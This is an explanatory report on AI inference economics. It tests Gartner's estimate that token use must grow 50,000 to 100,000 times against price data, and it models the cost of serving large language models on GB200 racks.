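# Forecasting inference compute and token prices: can AI use grow a hundred-thousandfold in three years?

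## Tokens, inference and what a hundred-thousandfold increase means

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. During training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Inference is running the trained model. A person or program sends it a question or a job, and chips in a data centre compute an answer from the weights, which no longer change. A developer trains a given model roughly once, but inference happens every time someone or something uses it, so the total amount of inference grows with use.

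Inference is usually measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text or other data. The research firm Gartner (2026) takes a token to be 3.5 bytes, or about four characters. Gartner's estimate that token use must rise 50,000 to 100,000 times also prompted the question of how far inference can grow. Whether such an estimate is believable depends first on what it counts, because chips, tokens, finished work, prices and money can move at different speeds, and sometimes in opposite directions.

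### Input, output and cached tokens

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 words of English. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. Spaces and capitals matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it are three different tokens. Different models also split the same text differently, and the ratio of tokens to words varies by language. Two companies' token counts are therefore in slightly different units.

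Input tokens are everything sent to the model in a request, including the question and any documents, instructions or earlier conversation. Output tokens are what the model generates. Some models reason at length before they answer. The user never sees most of that text, but OpenAI bills it as output, so a one-line answer can be expensive. Cached tokens are input that the provider has already processed and can reuse, as when someone asks ten questions in a row about the same long contract.

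These categories have very different prices. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable public model, at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million cached tokens. Output costs more partly because chips can process a whole prompt at once but have to generate the answer one token at a time (engineers call these stages prefill and decode).

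Token counts vary greatly depending on whether they include input. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, models ordinary use as requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and long sessions with coding agents as 128,000 and 1,000. The total is nine times the output count in the first case and 129 times in the second. A company whose customers moved from chat to long coding sessions could therefore report about a fourteenfold rise in total tokens without generating any more output.

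### How companies sell inference

Software developers mostly buy inference by the token through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to a model. The published rate for a model is its list price, but few customers pay it on every token. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-6.2 Astra at half the standard rate, at double the rate in a faster mode, and at triple the rate in the fastest mode, which rises to six times the standard rate in March 2027. Customers who can wait up to eight hours for a background request get 40 per cent off. A million input tokens sent to the model can cost from $4 to $24, before any discount that a large customer negotiates.

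Providers charge more for speed because it costs more to deliver. They can make each answer arrive sooner by spreading the work over more chips, but this raises the cost of every token, according to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*.

Individuals more often pay a flat monthly fee. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model sold both ways, to subscribers on several plans and to developers at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A subscriber's price per token depends on how much they use. Someone who pays $20 a month and uses 10 million tokens pays $2 per million, while someone who uses 100 million pays 20 cents per million. Some use is free, such as the AI summaries that appear above search results. Free tokens add to the token count and occupy chips, but they don't add to customers' spending on tokens.

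All this makes the effective price, the average that customers really pay per million tokens, hard to read off a price list. The billing rule in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card Enterprise Token Based Pricing* is simple enough:

cost = (input tokens × input rate) + (cached tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

At the standard rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, a request with 8,000 fresh input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 10.4 cents, or $11.56 per million tokens. A coding request with 25,000 input tokens, four-fifths of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens costs 8.8 cents, or $3.38 per million, excluding the fee for storing the cached text. The effective price per token is about 70 per cent lower for the coding request, at the same list prices.

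### What a forecast might be counting

*Inference compute* is the physical capacity that runs models. Chips differ, so analysts express capacity as an equivalent number of one standard chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the Nvidia H100, which is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. By this measure, Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one.

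Total AI compute exceeds inference compute because developers also need chips for training and research. Epoch AI attributes most of Anthropic's 2025 compute expenses to training and research. A company in that position could double or triple its inference compute without acquiring more chips, by moving chips from research to inference.

Operations per second is also an incomplete measure because inference depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that includes both. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that inference performance can improve much more than raw speed suggests.

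*Token count* is the total number of input and output tokens that models process in a period. It is a poor measure of useful work, because one model may take 20,000 tokens to fix a software bug that another fixes in 2,000.

*Quality-adjusted output* is the amount of work of a fixed quality that all inference compute together could do. If a new model does the same job as well as an old one with a tenth of the compute, quality-adjusted output rises tenfold on the same chips, while the token count might rise, fall or stay the same. Nobody measures quality-adjusted output directly, so analysts have to infer it from tests of what models can do and the resources they need to do it.

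*Price* has at least four meanings. List price and effective price both refer to tokens. A quality-adjusted price is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance with whichever model is cheapest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measure this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, by looking for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. Their figure is a cost per question, so it reflects both how many tokens a model needs and what each token costs. The price per completed task is the cost of finishing a piece of work, including failed attempts. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculated the change in posted prices, quality-adjusted prices and prices per completed task for the same market and got three different answers, so the percentage by which "the price of AI" has fallen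 depends on which price is measured.

*Spending* is what customers pay for inference, which equals sellers' revenue from it. It excludes companies' investment in data centres, which also covers training and years of future capacity.

### Two identities

Two equations link most of these quantities.

token count = inference compute × tokens per unit of compute

spending = effective price × token count

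Both equations are true by definition. The billing rule above is the second equation applied to a single customer, with the tokens sorted by category. Growth factors multiply just as the quantities do, so if the token count rises 1,000-fold while the effective price falls to a hundredth, spending rises tenfold. Neither equation shows cause and effect. Cheap tokens may bring in new users, or a rush of users may push prices up, and the second equation holds in both cases.

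Tokens per unit of compute is the least familiar term. It covers everything that the chip count leaves out: the size of the model, the quality of the software, the length of the texts, the speed users expect and the time chips sit idle. If the measure of compute ignores better memory, that improvement is counted here too. The term can vary enormously on the same hardware. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's stock of Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model. They could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens per request, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000. If input tokens are counted as well, the totals are 180 billion and about 65 billion a second, a much smaller gap.

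Token use, chip counts and spending can grow at very different rates. A hypothetical company starts with 1,000 chips that process a trillion tokens a month. Its customers pay an average of $5 per million tokens, or $5 million a month. Three years later, the company has 10,000 chips of the same kind. It has moved its customers to a smaller model that needs a tenth of the compute per token, better software has raised throughput fivefold, and heavier use of cached input has doubled it again. Each chip now handles 100 times as many tokens, so the company processes 1,000 times as many in total, or a quadrillion a month. The average price has fallen by a factor of 200, to 2.5 cents per million tokens, so customers spend $25 million a month, five times as much as before.

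So the same company has grown 10 times measured by hardware, 1,000 times by tokens and 5 times by spending. Suppose also that a typical job now takes 20 times as many tokens, because the new model reasons at length before it answers. The company then completes 50 times as many jobs as before, and the price per job has fallen to a tenth, even though the price per token has fallen to 1/200.

### The arithmetic of growth

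A 100,000-fold increase is nearly 17 doublings. To grow that much in three years, a quantity has to double roughly every 2.2 months, or multiply by about 46 each year. Over four years, it has to double every 2.9 months, or multiply by about 18 each year. Even the lower end of Gartner's range, a 50,000-fold increase in three years, requires multiplying by 37 each year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years | Time to reach 100,000 times |
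|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 8 times | 16.6 years |
| 3.4 times | 6.8 months | 39 times | 9.4 years |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1,000 times | 5 years |
| 25 times | 2.6 months | about 15,600 times | 3.6 years |
| 46 times | 2.2 months | about 97,000 times | 3 years |

Small shortfalls in annual growth compound into large ones. Growth of 25 times a year is more than half the required 46, but after three years it leaves the total at less than a sixth of the target. Tenfold annual growth would be extraordinary in almost any industry, yet it would fall short by a factor of 100. Forecasting errors compound in the same way, so a forecast that doubles the true annual growth factor will be too high by a factor of eight after three years.

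The starting point also matters. A product that launched last month with a few hundred users can increase its token use 100,000-fold and still be small. The same growth is a far bigger claim about the whole world's inference, which already occupies millions of chips.

The identities show what a hundred-thousandfold increase in tokens over three years would require. If inference compute grew by a factor of 3.4 each year, tokens per unit of compute would have to rise about 2,500 times. If customers spent ten times as much as before, the effective price would have to fall to a ten-thousandth of its starting level, for example from $5 to $0.0005 per million tokens.

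## Gartner's estimate that token use must grow 50,000 to 100,000 times

In April 2026, Will Sommer, an analyst at Gartner, gave The Verge a calculation of how much AI use would have to grow for investors in data centres to earn an acceptable return. His answer, in an article by Hayden Field, was that the world would have to use 50,000 to 100,000 times as many tokens. He worked backwards from the money:

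1. Companies will invest $6.3 trillion in data centres from 2024 to 2029.
2. Investors need a return of at least 7 per cent.
3. To provide it, AI companies need close to $2 trillion of revenue a year by the end of that period.
4. The world uses 100 to 200 quadrillion tokens a year (a quadrillion is a 1 followed by 15 zeros).
5. Bringing in the $2 trillion would take about 10 sextillion tokens a year (a 1 followed by 22 zeros).

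Ten sextillion is 50,000 times the higher estimate of current use and 100,000 times the lower one. Sommer was describing what investors would need, not predicting that token use will grow that much. The size of the number is a reason to doubt that the investment will pay off.

The base in step 4 is fairly well supported. Sommer told CIO Dive in July 2026 that the world was using about 300 trillion tokens a day, or about 110 quadrillion a year. At 10 sextillion a year, people would use more tokens every second than they now use in a day. Sommer also put current growth at 500 to 600 per cent a year, which multiplies token use by six or seven annually and would multiply it by 216 to 343 over three years.

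### The implied price

Spending equals the average price times the number of tokens, so steps 3 and 5 together imply an average price. Dividing $2 trillion by 10 sextillion tokens gives $0.0002 per million tokens, or 5 billion tokens per dollar. At that price, all the tokens the world now uses in a year would cost $20 million to $40 million.

Businesses pay thousands of times more per token than Gartner's estimate implies. Ramp handles corporate payments, so it can see what its customers spend on AI. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) reports that businesses paid an average of $2.50 per million tokens in March 2025, down from $10 a year earlier. At $2.50, AI companies could take in $2 trillion by selling 800 quadrillion tokens, only 4 to 8 times what the world uses now. At a tenth of that price, they would have to sell 40 to 80 times current use.

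The $2.50 average was already a year old when Sommer spoke to The Verge. The average price peaked for 2026 at $1.15 in March and fell to 68 cents by September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. OpenAI's business customers were paying 48 cents and Anthropic's 90 cents, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. In November, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported that the price had fallen a further 21 per cent in a month (*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The required growth in tokens is 15 to 29 times at 68 cents, and 20 to 40 times at 50 cents.

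Ramp's customers are American businesses, so its averages leave out consumers and everyone who uses AI for free. The worldwide average price must be lower, and Gartner's own numbers allow a rough estimate. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast that the world would spend $2.59 trillion on AI during the year. Communicate Online's *AI spending projected to reach $2.59 trillion in 2026* lists only $32.6 billion of that under AI models. Dividing that by 110 quadrillion tokens gives about 30 cents per million. This is probably too low, because customers also pay for tokens through software and cloud services, which Gartner counts separately. Microsoft alone has put its AI revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion, according to the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. But even 30 cents is 1,500 times the implied price, and AI companies charging that much would need to sell about 60 times as many tokens as they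 do now.

The table shows how much token use would have to grow at various average prices. The last column instead treats the $2 trillion as profit.

| Average price per million tokens | Tokens needed for $2 trillion | Growth needed if $2 trillion is revenue | Growth needed if $2 trillion is profit at a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (business average, March 2025) | 800 quadrillion | 4 to 8 times | 40 to 80 times |
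| $0.68 (business average, September 2026) | 2.9 quintillion | 15 to 29 times | 150 to 290 times |
| $0.25 | 8 quintillion | 40 to 80 times | 400 to 800 times |
| $0.07 | 29 quintillion | 140 to 290 times | 1,400 to 2,900 times |
| $0.002 | 1 sextillion | 5,000 to 10,000 times | 50,000 to 100,000 times |
| $0.0002 | 10 sextillion | 50,000 to 100,000 times | 500,000 to 1 million times |

### Ten per cent of what?

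The second reading arises because Sommer's calculation also includes a 10 per cent margin, which Futurism described as a profit margin on each token. If the $2 trillion is revenue, that margin leaves $200 billion of profit. But if it is profit, revenue has to be $20 trillion, roughly a sixth of the world's annual economic output. The price implied by 10 sextillion tokens then rises to $0.002 per million, still far below any price in Ramp's data.

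Neither reading matches the 7 per cent minimum return. A profit of $200 billion is 3.2 per cent of $6.3 trillion, while $2 trillion is 32 per cent. Futurism links the $2 trillion to "historic returns", which is a different standard from the lowest return investors would accept. A 7 per cent return would be $441 billion a year. At a 10 per cent margin, that would require $4.4 trillion of revenue, or 32 to 65 times today's tokens at 68 cents.

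The revenue reading is still more natural. Chips wear out or become obsolete, so their owners have to recover the purchase price as well as earn a return on it. Recovering $6.3 trillion over five years takes $1.26 trillion a year. Adding the $441 billion return brings the total to $1.7 trillion before electricity and staff, which is close to $2 trillion. On this reading, the 10 per cent would be a margin left after the cost of the equipment.

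### Gartner's own cost forecast

A month before The Verge's article, Gartner forecast that the cost of running a model with one trillion parameters (another name for the weights) would fall by more than 90 per cent between 2025 and 2030, or about one order of magnitude. Getting from 68 cents to $0.0002 takes a 3,400-fold drop, or about three and a half orders of magnitude, and getting there from $2.50 takes more than four.

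Gartner attributes the saving to better chips and infrastructure, better model designs, chips that sit idle less often, more chips built specially for inference, and moving some work onto users' own devices. It modelled one set of scenarios in which providers run everything on the newest chips, and another in which they use a mix of new and older chips and costs are considerably higher. The second set is probably closer to what most providers will pay, because they will own such a mix.

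The forecast concerns providers' costs, and Gartner expects providers to keep part of the saving. If they passed all of it on and the price fell tenfold from 68 cents per million tokens, AI companies would need to sell 150 to 290 times as many tokens as now to bring in $2 trillion. Gartner also expects models in 2030 to be up to 100 times as cost-efficient as the first models of similar size, which date from 2022. Much of that improvement has already happened, but even a further hundredfold cut would leave the price at 0.68 cents, 34 times the implied price.

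The forecast also implies a production cost for 2025. With a 10 per cent margin, a price of $0.0002 per million tokens leaves $0.00018 to cover costs. If costs fall tenfold by 2030, producing the same tokens must have cost $0.0018 per million in 2025. Ramp found that in April 2026 businesses were paying $0.07 per million, about 39 times that cost, for GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model in its comparison.

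Other Gartner forecasts suggest that the average token price will be harder to bring down. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that the inference cost of a typical job done by an AI agent, a program that works through many steps on its own, will rise more than fivefold through 2028. Sommer said that each new generation of AI would need "more, and often more expensive, tokens". If he is right, customers will keep switching to newer, more expensive models as the older ones get cheaper, and the average price will fall more slowly than the price of any one model.

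Agents could add a lot of tokens. In its March forecast, Gartner estimated that they use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. But even if every task moved from a chatbot to an agent that used 30 times as many tokens, people would have to give AI 1,700 to 3,300 times as many tasks to reach Sommer's figure. The actual increase in tasks would have to be larger, because agents already do some of the work.

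### Could tiny models bring the average down?

The average price of a token can fall much further than the price of any particular model if people switch to far smaller models. Sommer suggested to The Verge that tiny models embedded everywhere might sustain the business. A car, a thermostat or a spreadsheet might then process tokens all day without anyone asking it a question. This is the best defence of his figure, and it fits Gartner's advice to companies in March to send routine work to small specialised models and save the most capable ones for difficult, profitable jobs. Gartner's cost forecast doesn't include this shift, because it holds model size fixed.

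Suppose today's 68-cent token comes from a trillion-parameter model, and running such a model becomes ten times cheaper. The price would still have to fall by a factor of 340 to reach $0.0002. If cost is proportional to size, which is only roughly true, the average token in 2029 would have to come from a model with about 3 billion parameters. Developers already make models that small, so this isn't absurd.

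But prices would have to fall a long way from current levels. The most expensive model in Ramp's comparison, GPT-5.5, cost businesses $1.42 per million tokens, about 20 times as much as GPT-5-nano. Even if every customer switched to GPT-5-nano, the average price would be 350 times too high.

A more serious difficulty is that cheap tokens add far more to the token count than to revenue. Suppose AI companies earn half of the $2 trillion from capable models at 68 cents per million tokens and the other half from tiny embedded models. The capable models would have to process about 1.5 quintillion tokens, 7 to 15 times the world's current total. The tiny models would process the remaining 99.985 per cent of the 10 sextillion tokens, at an average price of a hundredth of a cent per million. Total token use would have grown 50,000 to 100,000 times, but the part of the business that resembles today's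 would have grown at most 15-fold.

It's also unclear who would pay for the tiny models' tokens, or where the models would run. A model small enough to embed in a phone or a car can often run on the device's own chip, and Gartner lists such devices among the reasons that inference will get cheaper. Data centre owners earn nothing from tokens processed on the device, unless its maker pays a fee to a company that rents a data centre. So tiny models could make a total of 10 sextillion tokens believable without bringing in enough money to repay the $6.3 trillion.

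### The investment and the return

The other premises can't move the result nearly as far as the price can.

Gartner's figure of $6.3 trillion looks low, if anything. Its May forecast put spending on AI infrastructure at $4.3 trillion for 2025 to 2027 alone. If spending stayed at its 2027 level for two more years, the total would reach $8.1 trillion by the end of 2029, which on Sommer's terms would require about $2.6 trillion of revenue a year. The comparison is loose, because Gartner's infrastructure category includes devices and rented computing as well as data centres. JPMorgan's estimate of global AI capital spending through 2030 is lower, at $5.5 trillion, but the bank had raised it from $5.1 trillion, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Builders don't appear to be slowing down. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the largest American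 cloud companies will spend $1.1 trillion on capital projects in 2027, up from $800 billion in 2026.

The required revenue could also be much lower. J.P. Morgan estimates that a 10 per cent return on current AI investments could require $650 billion of revenue a year, about a third of Sommer's figure despite the higher return. The two estimates probably cover different investments and use different depreciation rates for the equipment. At 68 cents per million tokens, $650 billion of revenue would require only 5 to 10 times today's volume. The required growth in tokens varies by a factor of four across revenue targets from $650 billion to $2.6 trillion.

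The 10 per cent margin is harder to defend. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that prices for renting AI chips rose during 2026 while token prices fell. A company that rents chips and sells tokens can therefore protect its margin only by getting more tokens out of every chip, and Phillips considers sustained profits unlikely any time soon. Chip owners are in a better position because they collect the higher rents whether or not the companies renting them make money. Some of the $6.3 trillion could earn a return, at least for a while, without a matching rise in token sales, with investors in those companies covering the losses.

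Not all of the revenue has to come from selling tokens, because the same data centres also support advertising, software subscriptions and ordinary cloud computing. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a conference in September that she would like to stop counting tokens and charge business customers for completed work, Roytburg reported. If other companies did the same, $2 trillion of revenue would no longer correspond to any particular number of tokens.

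Still, the $2 trillion that Sommer calculated investors need by 2029 is more than Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google together took in from everything they sell in their most recent financial years, which was about $1.6 trillion by Where's Your Ed At's count. Gartner's own forecasts for spending on models are far lower. Its May forecast has spending on AI models reaching $59 billion in 2027, and in an earlier forecast Gartner (2025) expected growth in the market for generative AI models to settle at 38 per cent a year by 2028. At that rate, spending on models would be about $113 billion in 2029, or one-eighteenth of the $2 trillion.

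## What it costs to produce a token

Providers pay for chips by the hour and sell tokens by the million, so the cost of a token depends mainly on how many tokens a chip can process in an hour.

### How a model serves a request

During prefill, when the model reads the input, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values. It uses them in a step called attention to work out how later tokens relate to earlier ones. The chips keep the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole input again for every new token.

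During decode, while the model writes its answer, the chips have to fetch its weights from memory for every token, along with the KV cache for the conversation so far.

Chips have separate limits on arithmetic and on memory traffic. Nvidia's GB200 rack joins 72 chips into one machine that can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and fetch 576 trillion bytes a second, according to Epoch AI. That is 1,250 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Prefill applies each weight to thousands of tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Decoding for a single user takes only one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), so the arithmetic units would be idle over 99 per cent of the time.

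Providers get around this by batching, which means running many users' requests together so that the chips fetch each weight once and apply it to all of them. But each user's context has its own KV cache, and the chips still have to fetch every one.

Arithmetic and memory traffic can mostly happen side by side, because a chip can load the next layer of weights while it computes the current one. The slower of the two therefore sets the pace:

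time = max(compute time, data-movement time)

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, add a term for the delay when chips have to wait for one another.

### One rack serving Kimi K2.6

In May 2026, Epoch AI used this rule to estimate how fast a GB200 rack could run Kimi K2.6. The model has one trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Each weight takes up half a byte, so the full set is 500 gigabytes. Every request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and B is the number of users the rack serves at once.

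In prefill, each token requires one multiplication and one addition per active weight, or 64 billion operations. For 8,000 tokens that is 512 trillion operations, which take the rack 0.7 milliseconds (ms). Attention brings the computing time to about 1 ms per user. Fetching the weights takes 0.9 ms, but the rack does it only once for the whole batch.

During decode, the rack has to read the 500 gigabytes again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 ms in total. Each user's KV cache averages about 280 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times adds 0.5 ms per user.

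| Stage | Arithmetic | Data movement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill (8,000 tokens) | 1 ms × B | 0.9 ms + 0.0005 ms × B |
| Decode (1,000 tokens) | 0.5 ms × B | 868 ms + 0.5 ms × B |
| Both | 1.5 ms × B | 869 ms + 0.5 ms × B |

While the rack waits for data in decode, it can use its idle arithmetic units for the next batch's prefill, a trick called chunked prefill. The two stages then overlap, and a full cycle takes:

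cycle time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) ms

The two sides are equal at about 870 users. Below that number, memory traffic limits the speed, and each extra user slows the others only slightly. By this formula, one user gets about 1,150 output tokens a second, 100 users get 109,000 between them, and 870 users get 667,000. Above 870 users, arithmetic limits the speed, so extra users slow everyone down without raising the total.

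Epoch AI's article puts the arithmetic in decode at 0.3 ms per user in one step of the calculation and 0.5 ms in the final formula. The table uses 0.5 ms because the crossover at 870 users is calculated from that value. With 0.3 ms, the crossover would come at about 1,090 users.

Real racks are slower. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, a model that appears to have the same design. The runs came from InferenceX, a public benchmark by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per step. This cut the estimate from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. (The article also gives the first figure as 610,000.) Most of the loss comes from the slower arithmetic, since 65 per cent of 667,000 is 433,000. A larger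 batch can spread the fixed delay and the slow fetching of weights over more tokens, but it can't make the arithmetic faster.

Even 400,000 looks high compared with direct measurements. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* lists 4,594 tokens a second per GB200 chip, including input, when each user receives 50 tokens a second. Counting only output, 72 chips produce about 37,000 tokens a second, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate. A separate SemiAnalysis comparison lists nearly twice the throughput at a higher speed per user, which would be impossible on the same setup. Some of its results count only the chips that do prefill or only those that do decode, which may explain the difference.

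Epoch AI assumed that users would accept 35 tokens a second, but slower service explains little of the gap. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* reports that throughput rises by only 37 per cent when the speed per user drops from 50 to 30 tokens a second. The B200 is a chip of the same generation, but Nvidia sells it in smaller servers. A more likely reason for the gap is that the largest runs behind the calibration used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation.

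An industry test gives some support to the higher figure. StorageReview reported that four racks of the slightly newer GB300 processed millions of tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model, or at least half a million per rack. Epoch AI's number is best read as what a finely tuned rack could do for users who accept slow responses, and SemiAnalysis's as what public software delivers at a comfortable speed.

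### From tokens per second to dollars

A GB200 costs a large cloud company that owns it $1.86 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*. Smaller specialised clouds pay $2.26, and the retail rate is $2.60. At $1.86, a 72-GPU rack costs $134 an hour. If it produces 400,000 output tokens a second, or 1.44 billion an hour, each million costs 9.3 cents. Counting input tokens as well lowers the cost to 1 cent per million. At the throughput SemiAnalysis measured, the cost is 11 cents per million input and output tokens combined, or about $1 per million output tokens.

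These costs are low mostly because of batching, which lets a rack serve many users at once. By Epoch AI's uncalibrated formula, a million output tokens would cost about $32 on a rack with one user and less than 6 cents on a rack with 870. The $32 figure is somewhat too high, because a rack with few users can skip the weights that none of their tokens need.

Generating tokens faster for each user requires smaller batches, which raises the cost per token. SemiAnalysis measured the cost of running Kimi K2.6 on B200 chips at 10 cents per million tokens when each user gets 30 tokens a second, 32 cents at 100 tokens a second, and 99 cents at 150.

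The hourly rate for the same hardware can also change. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found that the median advertised price for the newest chips without a long contract was $5.45 an hour in November. At that rate, SemiAnalysis's 11 cents becomes 33 cents.

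### Why long contexts cost so much more

The compute needed to process an input grows faster than the input's length. In prefill, the model compares each token with the ones before it, so the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the length. An input of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000 and needs 256 times as much of this arithmetic. By Epoch AI's formulas, prefill as a whole takes roughly a hundred times as long.

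Long contexts slow decode too. At 128,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6's KV cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes per user, and the rack has to read all of it for every token it writes for that user. Long caches also fill the memory, so fewer users fit and each read of the weights serves fewer of them. Davies and colleagues modelled DeepSeek-V3 on 128 chips and found that maximum output fell from 1.5 million tokens a second with 4,000 tokens of context to 112,000 tokens a second with 128,000 tokens of context, not counting any prefill.

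Applying the proportions of Epoch AI's worldwide estimates to one rack, at $134 an hour, gives these costs:

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens | Cost per million tokens, input included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 400,000 | $0.09 | $0.010 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 120,000 | $0.31 | $0.012 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 10,000 | $3.72 | $0.029 |

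An output token in the last row costs 40 times as much as one in the first, but the average token costs only about three times as much. A provider could report a modest rise in its cost per token while the cost of each answer rose much more.

### Moving fewer bytes

Decode spends most of its time fetching data, so the most direct way to make it cheaper is to shrink the data. At the older standard of 16 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 would take up 2 terabytes instead of 500 gigabytes, and fetching it would take four times as long in every decode step. *The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM* (2025) reports that many providers were still using 8 bits in late 2025 and predicts that 4-bit formats will be widespread within three years.

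There isn't much room left to shrink the weights. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, can store them at 3.125 bits each. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculate in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that this would make Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, about a quarter smaller than a common 4-bit format does. The chip turns the weights back into 8-bit numbers before multiplying them, so the format reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. Even a model that somehow worked well with one bit per weight would still move a quarter as much data as a 4-bit model.

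Sparse models save arithmetic instead. Kimi K2.6 consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it does about a thirtieth of the arithmetic of a model that used all trillion weights. But the tokens in a large batch together use nearly every expert, so the rack still has to store and fetch all the experts' weights. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list sparse models among the trends that make inference harder, because such models need more memory and more communication between chips.

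Making models even sparser would save only some of the arithmetic, because attention would still need as much as before. In the Kimi example, the weights account for about 0.8 of the 1.5 ms of arithmetic per user, and attention accounts for the rest. Halving the number of weights used per token would save about a quarter of the arithmetic, and using almost none would save about half.

The third target is the KV cache. Kimi K2.6 compresses it to about 35 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3 405B, an older open model from Meta, needs about 250 kilobytes, according to Davies and colleagues' figures. Epoch AI says the compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention during decode, so it is worthwhile only when memory is the bottleneck. Sparse attention, in which the model uses only some of the earlier tokens, reduces both the arithmetic and the demand on memory. It probably has more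 room for further savings than the other methods here, but mainly with long contexts. For short requests, *The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM* predicts only modest savings.

### Guessing ahead and reusing work

Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to predict the next several tokens. The main model then checks all the predictions in one pass, so it fetches its weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. Epoch AI estimates that the best current versions triple decoding speed at a given batch size and raise the throughput of whole requests by 1.6 to 2 times. The method doesn't help if arithmetic is already the bottleneck.

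Better guessing can't increase the number of tokens per pass very much, because one wrong guess invalidates all the guesses after it. If each guess has an 80 per cent chance of being right, even an unlimited number of guesses would yield only five tokens per pass on average.

Caching lets a rack skip prefill for input it has already processed. In the Kimi example, prefill takes 1 of the 1.5 ms of arithmetic, so a rack with every input token cached could serve at most three times as many requests. Caching saves far more on long inputs, where prefill makes up a larger share of the arithmetic. Epoch AI treated every request as new, so a coding session that repeatedly sends the same text would cost much less than the figure in the last row of the table.

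SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, a snapshot from November 2026, puts the cost of running Qwen3.5 on B200 chips at 4.4 cents per million tokens for ordinary requests and 0.7 cents for long agent sessions. The agent sessions probably cost less because most of their input was cached. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agent sessions cost about a tenth of a cent per million tokens, only about five times the $0.0002 that Gartner's estimate implies. If agents keep rereading the same text, the world's token count could rise a long way towards 10 sextillion at an affordable cost, but much of the increase would come from processing the same text again.

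Rereading still adds to the cost, however. An agent's context grows as it works, and the agent rereads all of it at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the agent rereads 90,000 cached tokens over 10 steps and 9.9 million over 100 steps. Ten times as many steps therefore require 110 times as much rereading.

The gains from these methods also overlap. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* tested four improvements on coding sessions of about 200,000 tokens: sending requests to chips that already hold their cache, speculative decoding, using separate chips for prefill and decode, and moving caches out of the chips' main memory. Together they roughly tripled throughput per chip.

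### Larger racks and specialised chips

Joining more chips gives them more total memory, so they can hold more users' caches, and each chip stores a smaller share of the weights. In SemiAnalysis's tests, each chip in a 72-chip GB200 rack processed 2.4 times as many tokens as a B200 at 64 tokens a second per user, though the counting problem mentioned earlier may inflate this figure. At 103 tokens a second per user, there was no advantage.

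Communication limits how many chips can usefully share a model. They have to exchange small messages constantly, and Davies and colleagues found that each exchange must take about a millionth of a second or the extra memory speed is wasted. Nvidia plans systems of 144, 576 and eventually 1,152 linked chips. According to *GTC 2026 recap* (2026), a report on the company's annual conference, the largest are unlikely to pay for themselves, because a single bent pin can already put a whole GB200 rack out of service.

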